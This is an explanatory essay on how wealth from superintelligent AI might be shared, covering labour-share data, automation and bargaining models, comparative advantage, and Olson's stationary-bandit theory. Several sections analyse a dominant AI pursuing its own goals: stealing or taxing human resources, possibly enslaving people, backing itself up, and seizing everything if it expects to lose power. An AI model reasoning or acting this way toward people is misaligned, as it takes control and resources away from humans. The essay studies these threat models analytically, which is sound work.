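# Sharing the gains from superintelligent AI, and whether those who control it would need to trade with everyone else

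## How people get a share of new wealth, and why superintelligence could change it

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that is far more capable than people at practically every task. With it, AI and robots could do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. Whoever controls the AI could then own most of what the economy produces. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how everyone else would get a share and whether those in control would have any reason to trade with them.

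Almost all new wealth, including the gains from ordinary technologies, reaches people through wages, ownership, taxes and transfers, or lower prices. When a bakery buys a better oven, for example, the bakers may earn more because each of them bakes more bread, and the owner may make a larger profit. The government taxes these wages and profits and spends the money on pensions and schools. Customers may pay less for a loaf.

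### The four channels today

Most people of working age live mainly on wages. The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. For American businesses outside farming, it was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest level since the series began in 1947, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was about 65% in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search company. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) uses a broader measure, the share of all income earned in the United States that goes to employees' pay and benefits. It reports that this share was 49.6% in the same quarter and that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

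Worldwide, the fall has been much gentler, from 53.0% in 2014 to 52.4% in 2024, according to the *WESO Update May 2025* (2025) from the ILO, the United Nations' labour agency. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that the ILO's measure includes what self-employed people earn from their own work. The American figure of 49.6% covers only employees.

Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, American hourly compensation rose 0.7% after inflation while output per hour rose 2.4%, so other incomes grew faster than pay. The decline in workers' share is not good evidence about AI, because it began decades ago. GDN Online, reporting on the figures in August 2026, attributed it to weaker unions and globalisation, among other causes.

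The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of machines, buildings, land and firms. Subtracting 49.6 from 100 would overstate it, because the remainder also includes taxes on production and the earnings of self-employed people. Corporate earnings alone were 13.37% of US output in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). They had grown 23% in a year, while the economy grew 6% before adjusting for inflation.

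Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, disputes that shareholders are taking what workers have lost, pointing out that wages and salaries grew 68% between early 2015 and early 2026, while dividends and interest payments together grew only 52%. After-tax profits grew 113%, but companies kept most of the increase to reinvest. The argument is fair about who receives cash but less convincing about who is getting richer, because the profit a company keeps still belongs to its shareholders and tends to raise the value of their shares.

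Taxes and transfers matter most to people who have neither a job nor much property, and they depend on politics more directly than the other channels do. Lower prices need no political decision, because competition passes part of the benefit of a better production method on to anyone who buys the product, but they don't help people who have no money.

### What full automation would do to them

Full automation is the condition in which AI and robots can do every task that production needs, so that human labour is no longer a bottleneck. The economist Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes the change with two formulas. Today's economy looks roughly like this:

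Y = A F(K, L)

Output (Y) depends on technology (A), capital (K) and labour (L). Firms can always build more machines, but nobody can quickly produce more workers. Labour is therefore the scarce ingredient, and as technology and capital have grown, employers have bid up its price. Output in the advanced countries has risen about 20-fold since the Industrial Revolution, and wages have risen with it. After full automation the formula becomes:

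Y = A F(K, L + M)

M is the work done by AI and robots. The plus sign means that a unit of machine work can exactly replace a unit of human work, so employers have no reason to pay a person more than the equivalent machine costs. People's share of total spending on human and machine work is L/(L + M). If machines do nine units of work for every unit people do, that share is a tenth, and it approaches zero as owners add machines.

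How fast this happens depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has a limit. Korinek summarises simulations he ran with Donghyun Suh. If machines learn to do every task within 20 years, wages grow at first and then collapse before full automation, while output growth eventually reaches 18% a year. If machines need only five years, the collapse starts in year three. But if machines can never do some tasks, wages can keep rising, or fall sharply and later recover. The simulations show how wages can fall while the economy booms, but they don't help predict when this would happen, because the dates are inputs to the model.

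Lower prices might not make up for lost wages. Korinek, replying to some people in Silicon Valley who expect everything to become cheap, argues that what matters is relative prices, including the price of labour. If robots halve the price of a table but hourly wages fall to a quarter of what they were, a worker has to work twice as long to buy the table. He thinks that computers, robots and human labour may all become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food, because people can build more robots but cannot make more land. An hour of work would then buy less of these necessities, which would hurt people who own nothing and sell only their labour.

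Wages would shrink as a share of total income, and nearly all income would go to whoever owns the machines, land and firms. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, note that wage income has always been more evenly spread than capital income, so a shift from wages to capital income would widen inequality even if nothing else changed.

That leaves taxes and transfers. Korinek proposes giving "a small sliver" of the rapidly growing output to workers whose labour has lost its value, which could in principle leave everyone better off. Full automation would make such transfers far easier to afford. Bostrom and his co-authors calculate that 5% of world output would pay every person $40,000 a year once the economy had grown by a factor of 50 to 75. But the same three authors also explain why governments might not make these transfers. Rulers today need soldiers,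 police, officials and some public support, and this need is one of the main reasons they make transfers. Automated security and surveillance could remove it, and a regime's members could then keep more of national output for themselves.

### Who might be in control

The controlling group is the company, state, coalition or AI that decides what the most capable AI does. Bostrom and colleagues consider an extreme case in which one nation, organisation or individual owns and controls everything. They say advanced AI makes this more likely, though they do not call it likely. It could happen, for example, if whoever builds superintelligence first gains enough of an advantage to decide the future alone.

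It matters who controls the superintelligence. A company has shareholders and operates on the territory of a state that can tax it or seize its data centres. A state has its own army and no higher authority, though it may answer to voters. The members of a small coalition, such as a few executives and officials, have to keep one another satisfied. An AI acting on its own goals would need electricity and chips but no food, housing or companionship, and people might not know what it wanted. Among everyone else, the maker of a chip component that no one else can produce is in a very different position from a taxi driver.

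### A small bargaining example

Suppose a controlling group and the rest of the population can produce 100 together. If they fail to agree, the group gets 60 and the others get 10. Bargaining theorists call these amounts the two sides' disagreement points. Cooperation adds 30 to the combined 70, and if the two sides split the 30 evenly, the group gets 75 and the others get 25. The mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains, gives the same answer. If the group gets x, the product is (x − 60)(90 − x), which is largest when x is 75.

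Now suppose the group could cut the others' fallback from 10 to 0. It wouldn't need force to have this power, because being able to outbid everyone for land, energy and materials gives it much the same power. The fallbacks are now 60 for the group and 0 for the others. Cooperation adds 40, and an even split of that gives the group 80 and the others 20. The two sides produce the same amount as before, but the others lose a fifth of their income because the group could cut their fallback, even though it never does.

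| Situation | Group's fallback | Others' fallback | Group gets | Others get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side keeps what it has alone | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| Group can cut the others' fallback to 0 | 60 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Group can also produce 95 alone | 95 | 0 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| Group can produce all 100 alone | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| As above, but the others can destroy 20 | 80 | 0 | 90 | 10 |

The lower rows show the difference between getting less from a deal and ending up below the pre-AI baseline, which is how well off people were before the AI existed. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) builds an argument on this distinction. Here the baseline is 10, the amount the others had on their own. An agreement that gives them 20 is worse than 25 but still twice the baseline. When the group can produce 95 alone, the others accept 2.5 because the alternative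 is nothing, so a peaceful and voluntary deal leaves them far poorer than before. If the group could not take their 10, or did not want to, no deal could beat going separate ways, and the others would keep what they had.

Two kinds of leverage protect the weaker side in the table. The first is dependence, which means the stronger side loses output if the weaker side stops cooperating. The second is the ability to do damage. In the last row, the others contribute nothing but still get 10 because they could destroy 20. In Mohseni's model, each kind of leverage is a fraction of what the stronger side can produce. A stronger side that does not care about the weaker one will leave people above their baseline only if the two fractions add up to more than the share of resources people need to live as well as before.

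Greater output does not by itself make a group less dependent on other people. If it needs them for 40% of what it makes, it needs them for 40% however much it makes. Greater output does reduce their power to do damage, because a loss of 20 is a fifth of an output of 100 but a fiftieth of an output of 1,000. Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will also need people less, and he acknowledges that his model does not prove this. Much of the dispute over sharing depends on whether he is right.

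Some people may also have leverage while others have none. If the stronger side can buy the same input from several groups, those groups will undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Mohseni concludes that control over chips and data centres would protect the people who hold it, and that everyone else would depend on how those people chose to treat them.

Mohseni mostly treats the AI itself as the stronger party. He writes that if AI remains a tool, the people who control it are the stronger party, and the same reasoning applies to them.

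### Three questions that people often run together

In the bargaining example, neither side cares about the other. Real rulers, owners and perhaps AIs may care, and would then give something away without being pressured. There are therefore three separate questions about any controlling group: whether it needs other people, whether it wants to share with them, and whether anyone can force it to.

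Arguments about AI and wealth often answer one of these questions and treat the others as settled. The common claim that AI will create plenty for everyone is about what sharing would cost. The cost matters if the group has some wish to share, but as Mohseni points out, growth gives a party that does not care about people no reason to satisfy them. Similarly, someone who trusts the law to protect savings and pensions assumes that someone will still be able to enforce it against the group, or that the group will choose to obey it.

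People can get a share of wealth because those who control it need them, want to share it, or can be forced to, and any one of these can be enough. A state that needs nothing from its citizens may still look after them because its leaders want to, and a company that doesn't want to share may still pay because a court can seize its assets. So showing that a group is self-sufficient does not by itself show that others will get nothing. Self-sufficient here means that the group can produce everything it wants, including more AI and robots, without anyone else's cooperation.

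There are five views on these questions. The first is that other people will still have something worth buying. This argument usually rests on comparative advantage, which means giving up less of other goods than the other party does to make a given good, even if the other party is better at making everything. The second is that a dominant power would lose more by taking what others have than by trading for it. The third is that gains will depend on ownership, so people who hold shares, land or other claims on the AI economy will gain and people who live by their work will not. Mohseni and others hold a fourth view, that a self-sufficient group has no reason to share unless it cares about the others. The fifth and most hopeful view is that sharing will cost so little in so large an economy that even slight goodwill will be enough.

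## The view that other people will still have something worth buying

Even if AI outperforms people at every task, its owners might still find it worthwhile to hire them. People who hold this view assume that the law will keep protecting property and contracts, so that an AI company, for example, has to pay for whatever it wants from others.

Two centuries of automation support this view. The economist David Ricardo, who gave the theory of comparative advantage its classic form, feared around 1820 that machines would put workers out of work. Machines did take over most of the jobs of his day. Yet the share of Americans of prime working age with a job is higher in 2026 than at any time except around 2000, the economist Alex Imas of Google DeepMind said in a June interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Automation has also tended to raise pay, even as it reduced workers' share of income. Kausik (2026)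 estimates that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation would still raise wages in all 12 industrialised countries studied.

Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, said in the same interview that this record is less informative about full automation, because nobody has yet fully automated anything. Even in computers and electronics, only about half of the value goes to capital once the whole supply chain is counted, and that fraction has been stable. People still do something essential at some stage of making every product. The case for continued trade therefore needs an argument that holds even when people are no longer essential to production.

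### Why being worse at everything need not make a person worthless

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every conceivable task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs. He borrows a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because every hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend making deals. The secretary is worse at both jobs but gives up much less by typing, so typing is the secretary's comparative advantage.

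In Smith's AI version, a certain amount of computing power can do $1,000 worth of medical work in an hour, while a human doctor does $200 worth. The same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in that hour. Using it for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees patients, even though the AI is five times as productive at medicine.

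The argument depends on a shortage of compute, which limits AI but not people. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on, and its supply is limited at any moment. Econlib, an economics website, similarly describes people as short of time and AI as short of compute.

Technologists often reply that compute will become so cheap that the shortage won't matter. Smith answers that abundant AI would make society richer, which would create more valuable things for AI to do. Using AI for a haircut would then mean giving up an even more valuable use of it. If output per person reached $10 million, he writes, rich people would readily pay a person $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

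The evidence on the price of compute is mixed. Patel notes that better AI models have made each hour on an H100, a widely used AI chip, more valuable, so it costs more to rent in 2026 than it did three years earlier, even though better chips are now available. But for most of the history of computing the price fell steeply. Trammell interprets Moore's law, the regular improvement in chips, as meaning that the value of a computation has halved every 18 months. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy that goes to computing has been shrinking.

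### How far a wage could fall

An example shows why the price matters. Suppose an hour of compute can produce either 1,000 designs or, by running a robot, 10 massages, while a person can produce one design or one massage in an hour. The AI gives up 100 designs for each massage and the person gives up only one, so massage is the person's comparative advantage. But customers can also buy the robot's massage, which uses a tenth of an hour of compute, and if the two massages are equally good, nobody will pay a person more than the robot's massage costs.

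| Price of an hour of compute | Most a person can earn in an hour of massage | Most a person can earn in an hour of design |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 | $1 |
| $100 | $10 | 10 cents |
| $1 | 10 cents | 0.1 cents |

In every row, massage pays a hundred times as much as design, so the person's comparative advantage never changes. But at today's prices, someone who could live well on $100 an hour would starve on 10 cents. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the same objection in general terms: the principle implies that some human work will keep some value, but it implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

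Because only relative prices matter, a person's real wage depends on how much compute it takes to replace them and how much food and housing that compute would buy. Better technology reduces the compute needed. If an improved robot could give 100 massages in an hour of compute instead of 10, the limit on the human wage for a massage would drop from a tenth of the price of that hour to a hundredth.

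The example also assumes that hiring a person costs nothing beyond the wage. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a direct reply to Smith, objects that comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that fail far from the situations it was designed for. The assumption about hiring costs is probably one of them. Patel suggests that future production may be organised around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and do not communicate in human language. A person in such a process could slow it down or spoil the product. If instructing and checking the human masseur takes a tenth of an hour of compute, that uses up the saving that would have paid him, and his wage falls to zero even though he still has a comparative advantage.

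### What economists' models predict

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into very small tasks, rank these by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that the economy needs all of them. When machines take over a task, the workers who did it have to move into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. When firms build more machines, the remaining tasks become relatively scarce, which raises wages.

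Wages in Korinek and Suh's simulations can collapse before full automation if automation spreads to new tasks faster than firms can build machines. There are soon more workers than the remaining human tasks require, and the surplus workers have to compete directly with machines, which lowers everyone's pay. Building more machines can reverse the fall only while some tasks still need people. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could help workers considerably but would sacrifice a growing fraction of output.

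How low wages would be after full automation is less clear. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), Trammell argues that Korinek and Suh's low figure depends on an arbitrary choice. Their formula for today's economy has two adjustable numbers. To model full automation, they change one until machines can replace people perfectly, and hold the other fixed. Trammell points out that they could just as well have held a combination of the two fixed, which would have given a different wage. He reports that Korinek agreed, in discussion, that the choice had no particular justification.

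Trammell also questions the common intuition that cheap robots must mean low wages. The simplest formula for perfect replacement is:

Y = AK + BL

Here Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of human workers, A is how much each machine produces, and B is how much each worker produces. One more worker adds B to output whether there are a thousand machines or a trillion. Adding machines makes their owners richer without making workers poorer. Machines can push wages down only if they hinder people's work, for example by using up land or materials.

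Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where wages would settle if AI could do every job and compute kept growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or literature. The economy can't keep growing without more of the first kind, but it can grow without more of the second. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. A worker who competes with machines then earns:

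wage = A × C

C is the compute needed to replace the worker in the job where doing so takes the most compute, which is the tenth of an hour in the massage example. A is what a unit of compute adds to output. In Restrepo's model, A settles at a fixed number above zero, so wages neither fall to zero nor keep rising. This supports Smith's claim that human work keeps some value, but contradicts his claim that the value of AI's time, and with it how much people can be paid, rises without limit.

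Restrepo explains why comparative advantage wouldn't leave AI making all the designs and people giving all the massages. In Ricardo's example of two trading countries, only one of them has to specialise. If one country is vastly larger, the smaller one can't meet the whole demand for either good, so the larger country produces both and its costs set both prices. After full automation, AI is in the larger country's position, so its costs would set the price of massages as well as designs.

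Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If some workers carried on as they used to in a zone without AI, they would produce as much as before. A competitive market would employ them outside the zone only if they added at least as much there, so their combined pay can't be lower than it was. This result applies to workers as a group. People whose skills used to be scarce could lose a great deal, and if AI learns jobs suddenly, pay in each occupation drops sharply on the day a machine learns the last part of it.

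Workers would be better paid but would hardly matter to the economy. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of today's workers stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed." He compares the computing power of all human brains with an estimate that machines could eventually perform 10^54 operations per second. Even if each brain performs 10^18, the top of the range he cites, people would supply less than one part in 10^25 of the total.

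Workers could then earn a wage without having the power to bargain over it, although the two have usually gone together. A customer who can replace the masseur with a tenth of an hour of compute loses nothing when he quits. If every worker in Restrepo's economy went on strike, the owners of the compute would lose almost nothing. So even if his forecast about pay is right, the owners would not depend on other people's work, and workers could not demand a larger share by threatening to stop working.

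### Competition for land, energy and tools

Restrepo's result about total wages assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce things. Smith makes an exception for cases where something else, such as energy, is scarce too. He writes that comparative advantage protects people when something limits AI but doesn't limit them, and energy limits both. If owners could turn any amount of energy into more AI, they might bid up its price until ordinary people could not afford fuel or even food. He gives two precedents. Farming companies use most of the water in the Colorado River, at times leaving nearby households short, and crops grown for distant buyers are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

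Smith doubts that energy will be the main constraint. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that chips are hard to make for reasons other than energy. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he said readers could take it as a call for some legal limit on how much land and energy data centres may use. Such a limit is a sensible safeguard, but it changes the argument. People would then keep their living standards because they could make the owners of AI obey a law, not because the owners needed them.

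Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives the mathematics of a shortage of land:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

L is now human and AI workers together, K is other capital, W is land, and the three exponents add to 1. If workers and capital both multiply by n while the amount of land stays the same, wages are multiplied by n^−c. If c is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in AI workers and capital would cut wages in half, unless better technology at least doubled what everyone produced.

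Technology has more than offset this effect since the Industrial Revolution, and the article's author thinks it could do so for years after AGI arrives. But productivity can't grow forever. At only 1% a year, it would multiply by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, wages would fall, possibly further than they ever did in the past. When wages used to fall below what a person needed to survive, the number of workers shrank, which kept wages from falling further. AI workers would keep working as long as they earned enough to cover their electricity. The author guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. He adds that people might still live well on dividends or government support.

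How soon this could matter depends on the size of c. Trammell thinks crowding has little effect in an economy anything like today's, because only a small share of output currently pays for natural resources. The effect would be stronger in an economy thousands of times larger.

People could also lose access to tools, even if there were plenty of land. Suppose a baker can make $200 worth of bread a day with an oven, while an AI-run bakery can make $2,000 worth with the same oven. The AI bakery's owner can offer $1,000 a day in rent, but the baker can offer at most $200, so she is left with what she can make by hand. Building more ovens doesn't necessarily help her, because an investor will pay for one only if it earns at least as much as the same money would in an AI business.

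Trammell's model of an economy with two uses for capital leads to the same conclusion. Investors can put their money into production by machines alone or into equipment for human workers, and they move it until both earn the same return. In a version where workers and equipment contribute equally, a tenfold rise in what machines can produce alone makes investors cut the capital behind human workers to a hundredth of its previous level, and wages fall to a tenth of theirs. Wages avoid falling only if the tools that help people work also improve quickly enough.

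This is a more serious problem for Smith's view than a shortage of energy, because it doesn't require anything to be permanently scarce. It hurts some people much more than others. A baker who owns her oven can keep baking or rent it to the AI bakery for five times what she used to make, but a baker who has to rent an oven loses her livelihood. Restrepo's zone without AI has the same weakness, since the workers who moved there would need land and equipment of their own.

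### Services that buyers want from a person

All these limits on wages depend on buyers not caring who does the work. If a customer wants a massage from a human being, a robot can't provide it, so the price of compute no longer caps what the human can charge. Restrepo deliberately assumes that buyers have no such preference. He thinks enough compute can make up for any missing human touch, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI that knew them perfectly, never got tired and matched the best therapists in the world.

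Imas is less sure. He told Patel about an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When told there was only one copy, they bid much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When told there were 500, they bid much less for the human-made print and the same for the AI-made one. Imas concludes that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. The result is more encouraging for people who make unique works, such as portrait painters, than for people who make things in large numbers.

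Imas expects the effect to reach well beyond artists. AI might do a doctor's paperwork and make the diagnosis, but if patients will pay extra for a person to explain it and support them, the doctor keeps a job. Nobody knows how many jobs are like this. He says economists have not collected data on how much people would pay to keep a human involved.

Trammell thinks this kind of spending will probably remain a small part of the economy. He imagines an economist in Mongolia centuries ago predicting that once machines made transport, yoghurt and tents abundant, people would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and the share they spend on singers stayed tiny. Trammell expects AI to keep creating new products in the same way, though he says it could turn out differently.

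Even a small share of a huge economy could be a lot of money. How far it would spread depends on how the people who earn it spend it. Suppose the owners of AI spend 100 on human services each year, and the people they pay spend half of their income on human services and half on goods made by machines. The first group of workers receives 100, the people they hire receive 50, the next group receives 25, and so on, for a total of 200. If workers spent nine-tenths of their income on human services, the total would be 1,000. The money spent on machine-made goods goes back to the owners of the machines, which is why Patel doubts that an economy of human services could sustain itself.

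Owners also have to want these services. Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in his company, which uses its money to build data centres. Building a data centre employs people today, but after full automation robots could do it, and only what owners consume would create work for anyone else. Imas replies that rich people have usually accumulated wealth to be admired, and that they end up buying things and building libraries.

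The argument depends on who is in control. The directors of a firm or the leaders of a state are human and will probably want some human company. Imas says there would be no reason to expect an AI acting on its own goals to prefer dealing with people.

Governments could also reserve some jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic" and give priests and judges as examples. If there are enough of them, labour stays scarce and wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Trammell suspects that such rules would not last, because societies that let AI do this work would be more efficient and tend to outcompete the rest.

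### Horses and ants

People who doubt that comparative advantage will protect workers often mention horses. Horses were still good at pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but their numbers fell steeply. Smith argues that this happened because horses needed urban land for stables and human time for their care, and cars and trucks made better use of both. Replacing a horse had become cheaper than keeping it. In terms of the massage example, horses could no longer earn what they cost to feed and house.

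The comparison with horses is misleading in some ways. Imas observes that nobody cared whether a horse did the pulling, whereas people sometimes care whether a human provides a service. Horses also owned nothing and could not vote. People with savings, land or political rights can live on something other than their work. For people who have only their work to sell, and whose government doesn't help them, the comparison is uncomfortably close.

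People who think a powerful AI would ignore or destroy humanity often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) argues that this is because people can't explain a job to ants or agree on a price with them, not because ants have nothing to offer. Ants could do many things that people would gladly pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, guarding crops against other insects or staying out of kitchens. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for around $5. An AI could talk to people, so the obstacle to trading with ants wouldn't apply.

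In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's model as a formal version of the idea that an AI, however powerful, might pay weaker creatures to do some of the work because its own time has other uses.

Grace's argument is a good correction to the claim that the strong never have anything to gain from the weak, but it is a weaker reason to expect AI to hire people. She acknowledges that ants can do things humans can't, and that people may eventually have no such advantage over AI. Even if ants could talk, humans would probably stop hiring them to clean pipes once a tiny robot could do it for less than the price of the sugar the ants were paid, and a superintelligence would be good at building such robots.

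Her critics also point to animals that people can communicate with. A sheepdog understands instructions and rewards, but the farmer doesn't negotiate with it. He owns it, and his predecessors bred it to obey. Communication makes trade possible, but a much stronger party might prefer to take what it wants by force.

### Whether owners need customers

The value of everything an economy produces goes to someone as income, and whoever receives that income can spend it. This is an objection to another common argument, that the owners of AI can't let everyone else become poor because nobody would be left to buy their products. That argument sounds convincing because most companies today do depend on ordinary customers.

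Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Automation then raises output to 200, of which workers receive 10 and owners 190. Workers buy much less than before, and companies that make cheap clothes or family cars may go bankrupt. The owners have more than enough income to replace the workers' lost spending, but they want different things. Factories, or the robots that build them, can switch to producing private estates, spacecraft, medical research and more data centres.

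Imas told Patel that he had worked backwards from a widely read scenario, published by the firm Citrini, in which AI puts office workers out of work, their spending collapses and the economy shrinks. He found that output would keep falling only if owners came to want nothing more at all and also stopped investing. Both seem very unlikely during a technological boom, since an owner who has enough houses can still build more computers.

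Slumps caused by a lack of spending do happen. Imas mentions the Depression of the 1930s, though he notes that the economy's technical capacity was not expanding then as it would with AI. Sudden mass layoffs could plausibly cause a recession before owners had adjusted their spending and investment. During that time, companies selling mass-market products would have a commercial reason to support payments to the public.

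Owners would not have the same reason to give people money once the economy had adjusted. An owner who gives someone $100 to spend in his own shop gets the $100 back but loses whatever the goods cost him to make, so the gift is still generosity. He would be better off keeping the goods, or using the same machines to make something he wanted.

Today's AI companies need customers because they have to pay other firms for chips, electricity and buildings, and much of that money comes from the people and businesses that use their products. A company whose own AI and robots could produce all three would have far fewer suppliers to pay, and could stop selling to the public without giving up anything its owners wanted.

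## The view that taking would cost a dominant power more than trading

The argument from comparative advantage assumes that the owners of AI have to pay for what they want. A power strong enough to ignore courts and armies could take other people's land, metals and savings. Some economists argue that such a power would often take only a part, or pay, because taking everything would leave it poorer in the long run.

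In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) applies this argument to AI. He imagines a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips and places no value on human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own. Thompson gradually weakens the people's position and asks each time whether the AI would gain more by stealing the zinc or by doing something milder. His dominant power is an AI, but much of the reasoning would also apply to a dictator or a company that controlled one.

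### Theft that people can punish or escape

Suppose governments can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity and compute. The AI will buy the zinc if it expects punishment for stealing it. But people will punish a theft only if they lose more from the theft than from punishing it. If they lose 10 from the theft and would lose 3 by punishing it, they punish, and the AI, foreseeing this, trades. If they would lose 15 by punishing it, they let the theft go. An AI could therefore steal amounts too small to be worth punishing, unless people were willing to punish at a loss to deter the next theft.

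Thompson then supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that several equally strong AIs each dominate a territory and people can move some of their production between them. An AI that steals everything will have less to take next year. It does better to take only a part if:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the AI gets this year by stealing everything, s is what it then gets in each later year, once people have left, and T is what it gets every year by taking only a part. δ is the value it puts on next year's income compared with this year's, from 0 (it doesn't care about next year) to 1 (it cares equally). If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI takes only a part as long as δ is at least two-thirds.

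This protection works only if people can find a rival that takes less, and Thompson assumes they can. The AIs might agree not to compete, and people can't carry a mine or a farm across a border. The rival also has to want the people who would move to it. Many governments today recruit foreign engineers while turning away refugees, and an AI that had no use for human work would have no reason to attract either group.

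### A ruler with a lasting stake

If people have nowhere to go, their best hope may be a ruler who expects to stay. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) describes the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed his subjects heavily in the 1920s but also used his army to fight bandits. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry because he won't be back. A "stationary bandit" like Feng wants people to keep producing, so he leaves them part of what they make and protects them from other thieves. Olson compares him to a rancher who guards and waters his cattle.

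How much such a ruler takes depends on how people respond to taxes. Suppose they produce 100 when untaxed and work less as the tax rate t rises, so that output is 100(1 − t). The ruler's revenue is then:

R = t × 100(1 − t)

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler gets | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |

The ruler's best tax rate is 50%, which yields 25 a year. Alternatively, he could leave people untaxed until they had produced 100 and then seize all of it, after which they would produce nothing for him. A steady 25 a year is worth 25/(1 − δ) to him today, which is more than 100 if δ is above 0.75. If people already expect the 50% tax, they produce only 50, so he keeps taxing them rather than seize everything as long as δ is above 0.5.

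The ruler also has a reason to spend money on his subjects. If he takes half of all output, a road that adds $2 to output brings him $1, so he builds roads until the last dollar he spends adds only $2. A ruling group that also earns income in the same economy has a further reason to keep taxes low, because high taxes reduce its earnings. If the group earned a third of all market income in the example above, its best tax rate would be 25%. Olson uses this reasoning to explain why a democratic majority would take less for itself than a dictator. A group that lived on the output of its own machines would lose this reason to keep taxes low.

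A ruler who expects to lose power soon behaves more like a roving bandit. Olson writes that such a ruler gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes it would bring in during the rest of his rule. Many kings have seized property, refused to repay loans or debased the coinage. Thompson expects an AI to be more patient than a human ruler, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

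But an AI that lives a long time may still lose power. If a perfectly patient AI thought it had a 30% chance each year of losing control to a rival or a newer model, it would value next year's income at only 0.7 of this year's, and in the example with 100 to seize, it would seize the 100. Thompson also warns against a proposal from some safety researchers to build AIs that care only about the near future, so that they are less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. If such an AI became dominant anyway, it would have every reason to take as much as possible at once.

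Rulers may also want things other than revenue. The 2006 Marginal Revolution blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* objects that Olson treats rulers as profit-maximisers, which Stalin and Mao were not. Olson himself says that dictators do their societies the most harm through their appetite for military power, prestige and territory. Thompson's answer for AI is that avoiding waste helps with almost any goal. This is plausible for an AI with a goal of its own, such as making paperclips, but less so for a human dictator who controls an AI.

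Even when the argument works, people could end up far worse off than they were before AI. In the example, they keep 25 of the 100 they could have produced for themselves. Thompson accepts that the AI might in effect enslave them. He argues that it would still give them food, health care and education if these raised their output, and that it would have no reason for pointless cruelty.

### Refusing to produce without payment

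Weaker people may have some power even over someone who will rob them only once. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) studies west central Africa in the late 1800s, where armed caravans travelled inland to obtain ivory, rubber and beeswax for export. The caravans had most of the guns and could return to the coast before anyone caught them, so they often gained more by robbing a village than by trading with it.

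The villagers kept little in stock and demanded payment in advance. A caravan could not steal ivory that nobody had yet collected, so it handed over cloth, alcohol or tobacco and came back months or years later for the ivory. The villagers used up most of the payment quickly, which left little for the caravan to take back. Because the villagers owed them goods, the traders also had a reason to keep them alive and protect them from other caravans.

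Leeson's records fit this explanation. Mentions of such credit are rare in the first half of the century, when slaves were a major export, and common later, when ivory, rubber and wax had become more important. Keeping stocks low did not protect people from slave traders, who wanted the villagers themselves. Competition between caravans also helped producers. Leeson notes that a caravan without competitors could have paid them barely more than they would have had without trade.

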